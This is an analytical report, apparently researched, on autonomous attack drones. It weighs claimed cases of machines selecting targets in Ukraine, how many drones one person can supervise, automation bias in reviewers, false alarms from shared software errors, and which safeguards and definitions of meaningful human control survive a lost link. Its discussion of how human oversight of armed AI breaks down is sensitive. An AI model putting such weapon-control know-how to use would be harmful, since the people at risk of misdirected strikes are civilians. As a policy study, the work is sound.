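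The reported date is also hard to reconcile with the course of the war. Kokhanovskyy placed the test about two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) takes to mean mid-2024. But Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking at Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a local counter-attack or misremembered the year. Either is an ordinary mistake in a second-hand story, but it makes the event harder to match with anything in the public record.

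McAuliffe also doubts that the software really selected the targets, because some reports describe the drones as pre-programmed and someone may have loaded particular targets. It is also unclear how well the test went. A couple of soldiers and a lorry is a small result for ten drones sent to destroy everything in the area, and no account explains what the other drones did. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN cites the technology site Ars Technica as saying that nobody knows how these quadcopters compared with human pilots, and that sending drones to attack anything in an area risks hitting friendly troops or civilians.

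The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. According to Small Wars Journal, it is unlikely to do so because Ukraine officially fields no drones that select and engage targets without a person. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer in a drone regiment that had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved. Kokhanovskyy said the test was not repeated because of the defence ministry's rule. He now works on interceptors for Shaheds and would like to automate the last decision there too, so he has an interest in showing that autonomy works and that only a rule prevents its use.

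Small Wars Journal writes that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people. Saker made a similar claim in 2023. Kokhanovskyy's claim is better than Saker's because it adds a place, a number of drones and a result, but it still only merits the grade "claimed".

### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Fedorov, by then defence minister, made a similar claim about Crimea to The New York Times in July 2026. According to La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*, he said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system there for several months against fuel depots and military equipment, and that the tests had harmed no civilians. McAuliffe adds that the drone selects its targets without contact with a pilot and is not in mass production.

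Fedorov's account is stronger evidence than that of a company founder describing a test he did not see. As defence minister, Fedorov would have had access to the reports, and he was admitting to something that is hard to reconcile with his own ministry's rule. But he also had reasons to impress Russia and foreign buyers, and he did not say how many drones were used or identify a particular strike. His assurance about civilians is hard to check from outside because Russia controls the ground where the drones fell. A drone without a link also sends back no pictures, so Ukraine would have needed satellites, other drones or people in Crimea to learn what its weapons had hit.

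### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had chosen its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators who had examined this drone and others from the same series of attacks.

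The drones were Molniyas, a cheap fixed-wing type that Russia makes in large numbers. They had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found that the drones carried Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer from the petrol station drone was not encrypted, so the experts could open its stored terrain images and read its code. They said the code showed what kinds of object the software could recognise and attack.

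From this they inferred that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that on the approach the software picked an object there, probably a propane tank. The headlines *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) make the strongest claims. McAuliffe more cautiously describes "partial autonomy". Bondar, the CSIS researcher, also cautions that the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of a mission, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. If the reconstruction is right, the drone was still an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because software selected the object to strike. But a person had limited its choice to one petrol station, and the search area may have been only a few dozen metres across.

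A recognition error doesn't seem to have caused the deaths. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone missed its target, and La Nación reports that it crashed into a wall. There is no sign that the software mistook the victims for soldiers or propane tanks. If the drone had hit a propane tank, it might have killed the same people, or more. They were in danger because a person decided to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city.

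Air-defence officials in Zaporizhzhia say Russia has flown AI-guided Molniya drones at the city since May, aiming at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. La Nación writes that the reason for choosing these targets is unclear. Petrol stations are fixed in place and look much alike, which would make them convenient for testing recognition software, but this is a guess.

The checks made outside Ukraine concern only the hardware. Reporters from the Times saw the wreckage of two of the drones and photographed the Nvidia module in each. Nvidia confirmed that the part was a Jetson Orin and said it does not sell them in Russia, though resellers can supply them. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, and the account of the code comes from Ukrainian experts. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of its kind, which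 is fair if "documented" means that investigators have examined the remains. On the stricter scale used here, it is partly documented, but it is still the best-supported case of machine selection in the war.

### Trials

Tests outside combat are easier to verify because the people running them control the targets and cameras, but they show only what is possible. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a test in which no one could be hurt, where a Swedish drone selected and bombed a target using a map that a person had drawn. People set the boundaries and software chose within them, as Kokhanovskyy described near Bakhmut.

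American forces have used LUCAS, a low-cost one-way attack drone developed for the US, against Iran. Those attacks are evidence of precise mass, but the United States is still only planning to fit the drone with swarm software. Even with that software, the drones could be dividing up targets that people had chosen, as Auterion's quadcopters did in Maryland.

### Why wreckage and video rarely settle it

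Whether a drone chose its own target depends on its software and settings during the last minutes of flight. The explosion usually destroys both, so investigators have to infer them from what remains.

| Finding | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no spool for a fibre-optic cable | A pilot at any point in the flight | Fixed coordinates, or a picture of one object that a planner loaded |
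| No radio signal during the approach | A pilot steering by radio at that moment | Control by cable, or a link that ended after a pilot marked the target |
| An AI computer on board | Very little | Navigation, terminal guidance or target selection |
| Code that lists types of object | Software built only for navigation | Whether that function was switched on, and what it detected on this flight |
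| Video of the dive | A drone that simply fell out of the sky | Who or what chose the target |

None of these findings is enough by itself, but some are much stronger together. Recognition software on a piloted drone may only suggest targets to the pilot. A drone with no link has no pilot to receive suggestions, so the software would be useless unless it acted on its own results. This makes the Zaporizhzhia case persuasive, but some doubt remains about how much the software decided. The planner may already have known from photographs where the tanks stood and needed the software only for the final approach.

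Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode. Ukrainian officials say that some of the AI-equipped Molniyas did not explode and stayed largely intact. The Russians could easily encrypt the modules in future, and investigators may then learn little from even an intact drone beyond what parts it contains.

Video is of limited use in determining whether a person or the drone chose the target. Footage from the ground shows a drone diving, which looks the same in both cases. Footage from a piloted drone's own camera can show the pilot's corrections, as the slow approaches in Spider's Web did, but a drone without a link transmits no footage. Small Wars Journal notes that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations of the law harder to verify and easier to deny.

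The attacker has the best evidence, in the mission file and launch orders, but seldom has a reason to publish it. Companies like to advertise autonomy. Governments are more willing to expose the other side's autonomous weapons than their own, and Fedorov's statement about Crimea is more credible because it goes against that pattern. Even full disclosure might not end arguments about what to call these weapons, because there is no commonly agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, as UNIAN notes, citing the UN's disarmament office.

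### The record so far

| Case | Who reports it | A person chose | Software chose | Drones | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, India, 2025 | Indian news outlets | Area and types of radar | Which radar | Unknown | Claimed (the design is not in dispute) |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | UN panel | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown | Claimed |
| Israeli swarm, Gaza, 2021 | The Straits Times | Unclear | Nothing reported beyond searching | Unknown | Claimed as a swarm only |
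| Saker Scout, 2023 | Its maker | Unknown | Which object | "Small scale" | Claimed |
| V2U, from 2025 | Ukrainian military intelligence | Route, perhaps targets | Perhaps which object | Groups of unclear size | Partly documented |
| Swarmer and Pasika | Makers and users | The target | Routes, timing | Swarmer: usually 3 to 8 | Combat use well attested, machine selection not shown |
| Near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Kokhanovskyy | Area | Everything to be attacked in it | 10 | Claimed |
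| Crimea, 2026 | Fedorov | Probably kinds of target | Which object | Unknown | Claimed |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian investigators | One petrol station | An object there | About 6 in the group | Partly documented |

No confirmed attack has combined large numbers of drones with machine selection of targets. The largest group claimed to have selected its own targets was ten drones, near Bakhmut, and the largest supported by physical evidence is the group of about six in Zaporizhzhia. As far as anyone has shown, the raids that sent hundreds of drones at a time relied on fixed coordinates and pilots.

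The attacks on Zaporizhzhia come closest to an exception. Meduza reports that the drones came in one large wave after another but doesn't say how many carried the AI module, and nobody has published a count. If most did, Russia may already have sent dozens of self-targeting drones at one city within a short period.

Outsiders can rarely tell how a drone chose its target, so the lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it seems that none has occurred. A few self-targeting drones among 800 Shaheds could easily go unnoticed. Ukraine would probably notice a few hundred, because it collects a great deal of Russian wreckage, including drones that failed to explode, and its officials have been quick to publish what they find inside. Outsiders know less about Ukraine's attacks on Russia because Russia shares little about what falls on its territory.

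McAuliffe thinks that a battlefield with thousands of fully autonomous drones at once is plausible within a few years. The analysts who expect mature swarms to take two or three years mean drones linked by radio, but the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia apparently operated without a radio network. Each seems to have flown its own route and looked for its own target, so they were not strictly a swarm, and sending a hundred would take no more coordination than sending six. At a few hundred dollars per computer, equipping a hundred drones would add tens of thousands of dollars, far less than the price of one Patriot missile.

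## Can a few people supervise many drones and catch their mistakes?

Sending a hundred self-targeting drones takes little more work than sending six, but checking a hundred proposed targets takes about 17 times as much work as checking six. Keeping people in charge of a large attack therefore depends on how many drones one person can manage and how reliably that person notices the software's mistakes. Researchers have studied both, though mostly in separate experiments.

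### The fan-out formula

In research on human-robot teams, fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed estimating it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to look at the robot, understand its situation and give it new instructions.

Fan-out ≈ (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

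If a drone can fly by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can manage seven drones. After dealing with the first, the operator has 60 seconds to attend to the other six before the first needs attention again. A better autopilot that doubles the time each drone can fly by itself raises the number to 13, while a confusing screen that doubles the time each drone needs from the operator cuts it to four.

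Measured values are often of this size. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier tests in which people sent simulated robots on a search, and the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. The researchers who ran them suspected that the number depended heavily on the task, and the 2014 study found no such levelling off in some tasks.

*FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for drone pilots, used the same method to choose fleet sizes for an experiment with inspection drones. In preliminary trials, a drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds because it had finished charging, needed a new route, had lost GPS, or had nearly collided with something. Each manual takeover lasted about 38 seconds, including five to understand the situation. If every intervention took that long, one pilot could manage about seven drones. The researchers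 chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

The formula uses averages, so it is a poor guide to a saturation attack. Suppose each drone flies for an hour without help and then needs one 10-second decision about its target. One person could manage 361 of them according to the formula. But the drones have to arrive together to saturate the defence, and if they all need their decision in the same minute, one person can handle only six.

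### Six seconds for each target

Suppose 50 drones search an area and each proposes one target within the same five minutes. A single reviewer has six seconds per proposal to find the object in the picture, check whether the software identified it correctly, look for people nearby, and approve or refuse.

| Time needed per proposal | Proposals one reviewer can check in five minutes | Reviewers needed for all 50 |
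|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 50 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 15 | 4 |
| 1 minute | 5 | 10 |
| 2 minutes | 2 | 25 |

These are minimum numbers because they assume that proposals arrive at a steady rate. If 30 arrive in the first minute, most will wait, and a lorry that was alone when the drone photographed it may have people or other vehicles nearby by the time someone looks at the proposal.

An army could supply enough reviewers. Even 25 people for 50 drones is a small crew compared with piloted attacks, in which one drone can occupy up to six people. The data link is harder to provide, because it has to deliver 50 usable pictures despite any jamming and then carry 50 answers back.

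The default setting determines what happens to proposed strikes that nobody has time to review. If drones may strike only with approval, the attacker misses some targets when the reviewer is overloaded. If they strike unless someone objects, all the unreviewed strikes go ahead, and the harm from any mistakes falls on bystanders. A commander with 35 drones circling on their last few minutes of battery has an obvious reason to speed up approvals or change the default.

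*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, argues that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful in practice". The study cites earlier scholarship for this claim but doesn't test it.

Armies already use software to process more targets with fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps find and identify targets in images and other data. Using it, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. These figures measure speed and staffing, not how many bad targets the 20 people caught.

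### What the OFFSET trials measured

The best-known evidence that one person can supervise a large swarm comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Over about five years, teams took growing numbers of small ground robots and drones to mock towns on American military bases. In the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one team flew and drove more than 100 vehicles at once under a single "swarm commander". Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), who belonged to that team, answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

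The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, with an icon for each vehicle. He did not steer the vehicles. The team wrote a plan in phases before the mission, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. He could also order a "tactic", such as surveying the outside of a building, and let a central computer choose which vehicles to send. In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview about the study, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play in American football.

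Group orders let the trial's commander control far more vehicles than the seven or eight robots of the simpler experiments. The fan-out formula assumes that each robot needs its own share of attention, but one order to survey a building might occupy a dozen vehicles for many minutes. The vehicles also handled some tasks without involving the commander. For example, a drone with a low battery could call for a replacement and fly home.

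Adams and colleagues fitted the commanders with wearable sensors and fed the readings into software that estimated their workload every five seconds. The software classified 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours of measurement. Overload lasted three to five minutes at a time, often at stressful times such as a day of 29-mile-an-hour winds. Workload rose while a commander was adjusting a tactic and fell once he had sent it. Starting a prepared plan hardly affected workload.

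The commanders completed their missions despite three-to-five-minute spells of overload, but their exercise lasted three hours. In the example above, all 50 proposals arrive within five minutes, so a short overload at that moment could cover every decision that matters.

The study also had only two commanders. Both had helped to develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week, so their results show what experts can do. The workload software was trained on a different task, a simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft. It also estimated visual workload with a model instead of measuring it, which is a significant gap because the commanders worked in a virtual-reality headset.

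"One person" also leaves out many others. Staff changed batteries during the missions, and somebody had to walk through the launch area with a radio device to revive drones that had been "killed". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another OFFSET system, lists five human roles, from a swarm commander who set the objectives to field support staff. Someone else on that team operated the swarm so that the commander could concentrate on the mission.

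Most importantly for drone attacks, nobody in the Fort Campbell trial had to judge whether an object was a legitimate target. DARPA had marked the town with AprilTags, printed black-and-white patterns that a camera can read like a QR code. A drone read the number on a tag, and the software looked up whether it stood for a civilian, an enemy, a bomb or a high-value target. Moving 100 robots around a town is a real achievement, but because of the tags, the trial did not test whether a person could catch the software's mistakes in identifying targets. Buildings also sometimes cut off contact with some vehicles, and the commander could not have stopped those while they were out of contact, even if he had seen something wrong.

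### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies, and it could lead human reviewers to approve false targets. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a reliable machine. Reviewers with this aversion could exhaust commanders' patience by rejecting good proposals.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they had ten real ones, with parts of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their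 answer. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in training, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those who knew a little and 16% for those with the most knowledge and experience. This suggests that a short course in AI could make reviewers more trusting than no course at all. People who had got every practice aircraft right switched 18% of the time after advice from the AI, and those who had got none right switched more than 25% of the time.

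Switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these rates do not measure automation bias directly. The participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice. Harder rounds increased switching by about three percentage points, but they combined less time with worse pictures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of picture quality.

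In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Using a statistical model, they estimated how often participants switched to the wrong answer when the AI's advice was wrong. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could always work out the right answer, the chance was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

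Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser labelled as extensively tested as for one labelled as still in training, while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the label is accurate, but it would make cadets easier to mislead if a manufacturer exaggerated its testing.

Training is a plausible reason for the difference, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the public, although their advantage remained after the model adjusted for this. They also took the test three years after the public did, and ChatGPT came out in between. Finally, the cadets all came from one country, while the public sample came from nine.

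The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than over-trust. That figure is probably too high. According to the paper, it covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the paper counts 516 such trials for the cadets, and 236 people would produce roughly 524 if every easier round with AI advice were included. In many of those rounds, the cadet and the AI would already have agreed, so the cadet would have had nothing to reject.

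Even 8% may be optimistic for a real attack. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a drone reviewer usually sees a picture in which the software has already boxed and labelled an object. They looked at one aircraft at a time, with no queue and nobody shooting. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which the person misses something the software failed to point out. For example, a reviewer could correctly confirm that the object in the box is an army lorry but miss a family standing outside the box.

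Improving the software may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row is unlikely to study the next one closely.

### Two thousand civilian vehicles

The number of false targets that reach the reviewer depends on both the software's error rate and the number of civilian vehicles in the area. Suppose drones search a district that contains 50 military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones. If the software detects 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military, it will propose about 48 military vehicles and 40 civilian ones as targets. Nearly half of the proposed targets would be civilian, because the district contains 40 times as many civilian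 vehicles as military ones.

| Vehicles in the area | False-alarm rate | Military vehicles proposed | Civilian vehicles proposed | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 military, 2,000 civilian | 2% | 48 | 40 | 46% |
| 50 military, 2,000 civilian | 0.2% | 48 | 4 | 8% |
| 50 military, 100 civilian | 2% | 48 | 2 | 4% |

The second row requires software that makes a tenth as many false alarms, which could take years to develop. The third requires only a better choice of area, and its list has the smallest share of false targets. Raising the detection rate for military vehicles from 95% to 99% would hardly help, because it adds two real targets and removes none of the false ones.

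False alarms also use up the reviewer's time. The first row has 88 proposals, so a reviewer with five minutes has 3.4 seconds for each. If the reviewer accepted false proposals as often as the cadets accepted wrong advice, about three civilian vehicles would be approved as targets. At the public's rate, about seven would. Both numbers are far below the 40 expected without a reviewer, which is a strong argument for keeping one even when the review is hasty. They are rough guesses, since nobody measured those rates at 3.4 seconds per picture.

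A manufacturer's accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the mix of objects used in the test. A company could test its software on 50 tanks and 50 cars, get one false alarm, and truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 2%. At that rate, the same software would propose 40 civilian vehicles as targets in the district above.

### When every drone makes the same mistake

The base-rate example assumes mistakes are scattered at random among the 2,000 vehicles, but drones that run the same software will often make the same mistakes. If the developers' training pictures contained no white pickups with roof racks, for example, every drone might mistake every such pickup for a rocket launcher.

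In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues for caution because a flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon. He says an army therefore has to consider the damage that all of them could do before anyone corrects the fault, which he calls the aggregate damage potential. A single weapon's damage potential grows with the size of its warheads, the number it carries, the area it can reach, its speed of attack, and the delay before a person can step in. A one-way attack drone has a low damage potential because it can make only one fatal mistake, but a salvo of 100 drones with the same flaw can make 100.

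When drones tend to make the same mistake together, the average number of mistakes can stay the same while the worst case becomes far worse. Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones, and each has a 2% chance of hitting the wrong object.

| | Average number of wrong strikes per raid | Raids with none | Raids with ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone errs independently | 2 | 13% | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
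| All drones err together | 2 | 98% | 2%, with all 100 drones wrong |

Real drones would fall between these extremes. They see objects from different angles and in different light, so some of their errors happen separately, but they also share training data, which leads them to make other errors together. A commander who knows only the average error rate cannot tell how likely many drones are to make the same mistake at once.

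A clean record wouldn't help him much either. If the drones fail together in one raid out of 50, he has a 55% chance of getting through 30 raids without a single wrong strike. He might reasonably conclude that the weapon was safe and start using it near a town. If the errors were independent, 30 raids would have produced about 60 wrong strikes, and he would have known about the problem within the first week.

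Scharre gives an example from crewed aircraft. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Backup aircraft running the same code would not have helped.

Forty human pilots each look at the target separately, and if one notices children in the yard and says so on the radio, the others may stop. Drones running identical software in the same situation lack this check, because if one misses the children, they all will. Human pilots can also fail together. They will make the same mistake if they all have the same wrong map or the same illegal order, and they may all be equally tired.

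Shared software also weakens the safeguard of requiring two drones to identify the same target before either strikes. If their errors were independent, this rule would cut the 40 false targets in the district to about one (2% of 2% of 2,000), and the drones would still find 45 of the 50 military vehicles. If both drones make the same errors, the rule removes none of the 40. The second check has to come from something different, such as another company's software, a heat camera, or a person. A person is a less independent check if everything they know comes from the machine, as it did for the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

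Scharre sees limiting damage as the main value of a person in the loop. The operator may not prevent the first wrong strike, but can refuse to approve the second if they see the result of the first in time. In a saturation attack, 50 drones may hit within the same half-minute, before anyone can assess the first strike and stop the rest. Scharre makes a similar point about self-driving cars, where a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger at motorway speed only "the illusion of control".

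### Which safeguards work without a link?

Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do and the ability to correct it when it does something else. People can correct a drone only while they have a working link to it. If the link fails, they have to rely entirely on what they decided before launch.

Limits on area keep working, because the drone carries the boundary in its memory. They are also the most effective safeguard in the base-rate example, where a better area cut the false targets from 40 to two. But they depend on the drone having an accurate position. If jamming also disrupts its satellite navigation and the drone drifts by 300 metres, the boundary moves with it, perhaps across the public road beside an airfield. Software can also fail to respect a boundary, as in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge test, where drones proposed pickups outside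 the operating area. A separate, much simpler program that disarms the warhead outside the boundary would protect against that failure as long as the position is right, although the blast from a warhead detonated inside the boundary can still reach beyond it.

Time limits require only a clock, and they keep the commander's information about the area reasonably current. But a bus could still arrive from eight kilometres away during a ten-minute search. Designers also have to decide what an armed drone does when its time runs out, including where it comes down.

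Limits on the type of object also still apply after a drone loses its link, but they help least with recognition errors. An order to strike only rocket launchers does not protect a farm lorry that the software mistakes for one. Such limits work better when the target gives off something distinctive, such as the signal of a particular military radar, or when the commander picks a class that few civilian objects resemble, such as bombers rather than "military vehicles".

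Staged release means sending a few drones first, checking what they hit, and sending more only if the results are good. It is the best protection against shared errors. If the first ten of 100 drones all attack the wrong kind of vehicle, the other 90 are still on the ground and can be held back without a radio link. Someone still has to see the results, for instance from a satellite or a separate scout drone. Staging also gives the defenders time to reload, which in the earlier 80-drone example cut the number getting through from 44 to eight. An attacker who relies on saturation would lose most of its effect, so staging is realistic mainly against weak defences or in trials before a large raid.

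Group approval lets a reviewer accept several proposals with one decision. Ten groups of five would give the reviewer 30 seconds for each group, though still only six for each object. It makes sense for a column of tanks on a road, where the evidence about one vehicle is also evidence about the next. It would be reckless for unrelated objects across a district. With the 48 real and 40 false targets above, a random group of five would consist entirely of military vehicles only about one time in 20. Group approval needs the link until the reviewer has answered. (Whether one click for a whole group counts as meaningful human control is a separate question.)

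Abort commands need the link for longer than other commands do, and they fail when jamming is strongest. Designers can instead let a drone attack only if it has received new permission within, say, the last 30 seconds. Losing the link then stops the attack automatically. This gives the same protection as an abort command without depending on a message getting through, but the operator still has to notice the problem in time to withhold permission.

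| Safeguard | Does it survive the loss of the link? | Does it help with shared recognition errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on area | Yes, if the drone knows its position | Yes, by leaving fewer civilian objects to misidentify |
| Limit on time | Yes | A little |
| Limit on type of object | Yes | Hardly, unless the type is very distinctive |
| Staged release | Yes, if someone can see the results another way | Yes, for every drone not yet launched |
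| Approval of single targets or groups | No new approvals after the link fails | Yes, if the reviewer has time and a good picture |
| Abort command | No | Only if someone notices in time |
| Permission that expires | Yes, because the drone stops | Only if someone notices in time |

Reviewers can also do a better job without any change to the drones. They could enter their own judgement before the screen shows the software's label, as in the West Point test. Supervisors could also slip known false targets into the queue and measure how many each reviewer catches, as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. Both methods take seconds of reviewers' time, so they require more reviewers or fewer drones.

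Expiring permission is the only safeguard in the table that leaves the final decision with a person even under jamming. It is also the one an attacker has most reason to switch off, because the defender could stop the whole attack by jamming the link. Armies usually give drones autonomy so that jamming can't stop them.

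## What does "meaningful human control" require?

Permission that expires keeps a person in charge of a drone even under jamming, but that person may have only six seconds to look at each target. Diplomats and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the knowledge, time and influence that would make that person's role more than a formality. They have never agreed on how much of each is needed, but several groups have proposed conditions, most of which are specific enough to apply to particular attacks.

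### An answer to the British government

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on the law of weapons. A few weeks earlier, a defence minister had promised parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had considered an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting such an aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and that this could be legal if the control system properly assessed the rules of war.

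Both statements could be true at once, because somebody always sets at least the limits of a weapon's mission. The group therefore added the word "meaningful" and asked for control over each individual attack. It named three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why any particular object has been proposed as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

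*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the question of whether people should control the weapon, its functions of selecting and striking targets, or the individual attack. An army that can switch a weapon off controls the weapon, but may have no say in what it hits before then. At early UN talks, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland supported control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*.

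In the law of war, one attack can involve several shots at several objects. How much human control a group of drones needs therefore depends heavily on how large a single attack may be.

### Three attacks to compare

The rival accounts are easiest to compare on the same three attacks:

- **Fixed-coordinate salvo:** planners send 40 drones to a fuel depot 1,500 km away. The flight takes eight hours, and nobody can recall them.
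- **Marked vehicle:** a pilot finds an armoured vehicle on live video, marks it from a kilometre away and releases the drone, which hits it about 25 seconds later.
- **30-minute search:** a commander releases 20 drones to strike any armoured vehicle in a square of farmland five kilometres across. Software picks the vehicles, nobody has a link to the drones, and they shut down after half an hour.

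Only the search uses autonomous weapons in the usual sense.

### Conditions on each attack

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2021) was first written as a briefing for UN delegates in 2016. It starts from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue without understanding the situation does not provide that control.

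Roff and Moyes set four conditions for meaningful human control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the place where it will operate. A person must act while that information is still current and have some means of intervening in time. Finally, identifiable people must be accountable. Roff and Moyes apply these conditions to design and training before a war, to the attack itself, and to investigation afterwards. They also insist on control at the tactical level. A general who approves a campaign has not controlled each attack in it, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order.

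The marked vehicle meets these conditions most easily, since the pilot's information is seconds old and concerns one object. The salvo is predictable, but the planners' information is at least eight hours old by impact and nobody can intervene. Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending partly on the harm that could result. A salvo against an isolated depot might therefore meet the conditions, while one against a depot beside a bus station probably would not.

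Article 36 (2016) discusses a case nearly the same as the search, in which a weapon strikes individual vehicles within a group of fighting vehicles. The organization thinks this might be reasonable if the vehicles are in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the area grows, the commander knows less about each part of it and eventually is no longer judging a specific military objective. Article 36 doesn't say how large an area is too large.

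The same drones, with the same boundary and half-hour limit, could be under meaningful human control or not, depending on what the commander knew before launch. If a scout had just seen eight tanks in the square, the commander chose that group and the drones only have to find its members. If he sends the drones to find out whether any tanks are there, the software chooses the objective, which Article 36 rules out.

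Human control depends on how long a weapon operates as well as how large an area it covers, since civilians can drive into the area while the weapon is operating. Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer operating time always means less control, because the user is less able to predict what the weapon will encounter.

### Informed decisions and tested weapons

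In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) examined weapons that militaries already use without controversy to find what the human roles have in common. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and another computer guides the missile. A pilot bombing a planned target may not have chosen it. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire without a separate button press for each target.

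They concluded that control has three elements. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, those people know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon so that people can control it, and its operators have the training to do so.

By this standard, the salvo passes if the planners have good information. Horowitz and Scharre accept "fire and forget" weapons that nobody can recall, because trained operators understand what they will do. The marked-vehicle case also passes because it closely resembles the case of the fighter pilot's missile. The search could pass, although, unlike the defensive systems on their list, these drones have no crew watching them. The commander would need to know the area well, and tests would have to show that the drones stay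 inside the square and can distinguish a tank from a combine harvester. The software that proposed white pickups outside the operating area in the Pentagon's 2026 Swarm Forge trial would fail those tests.

The West Point study gives the training element some support, although training was not the only difference between the cadets and the civilians.

Horowitz and Scharre do not say who has to make the informed decision. It could be the commander who sets the rules of engagement or the one who orders a particular strike. The search looks much better controlled if an informed decision by the commander who sets the rules is enough.

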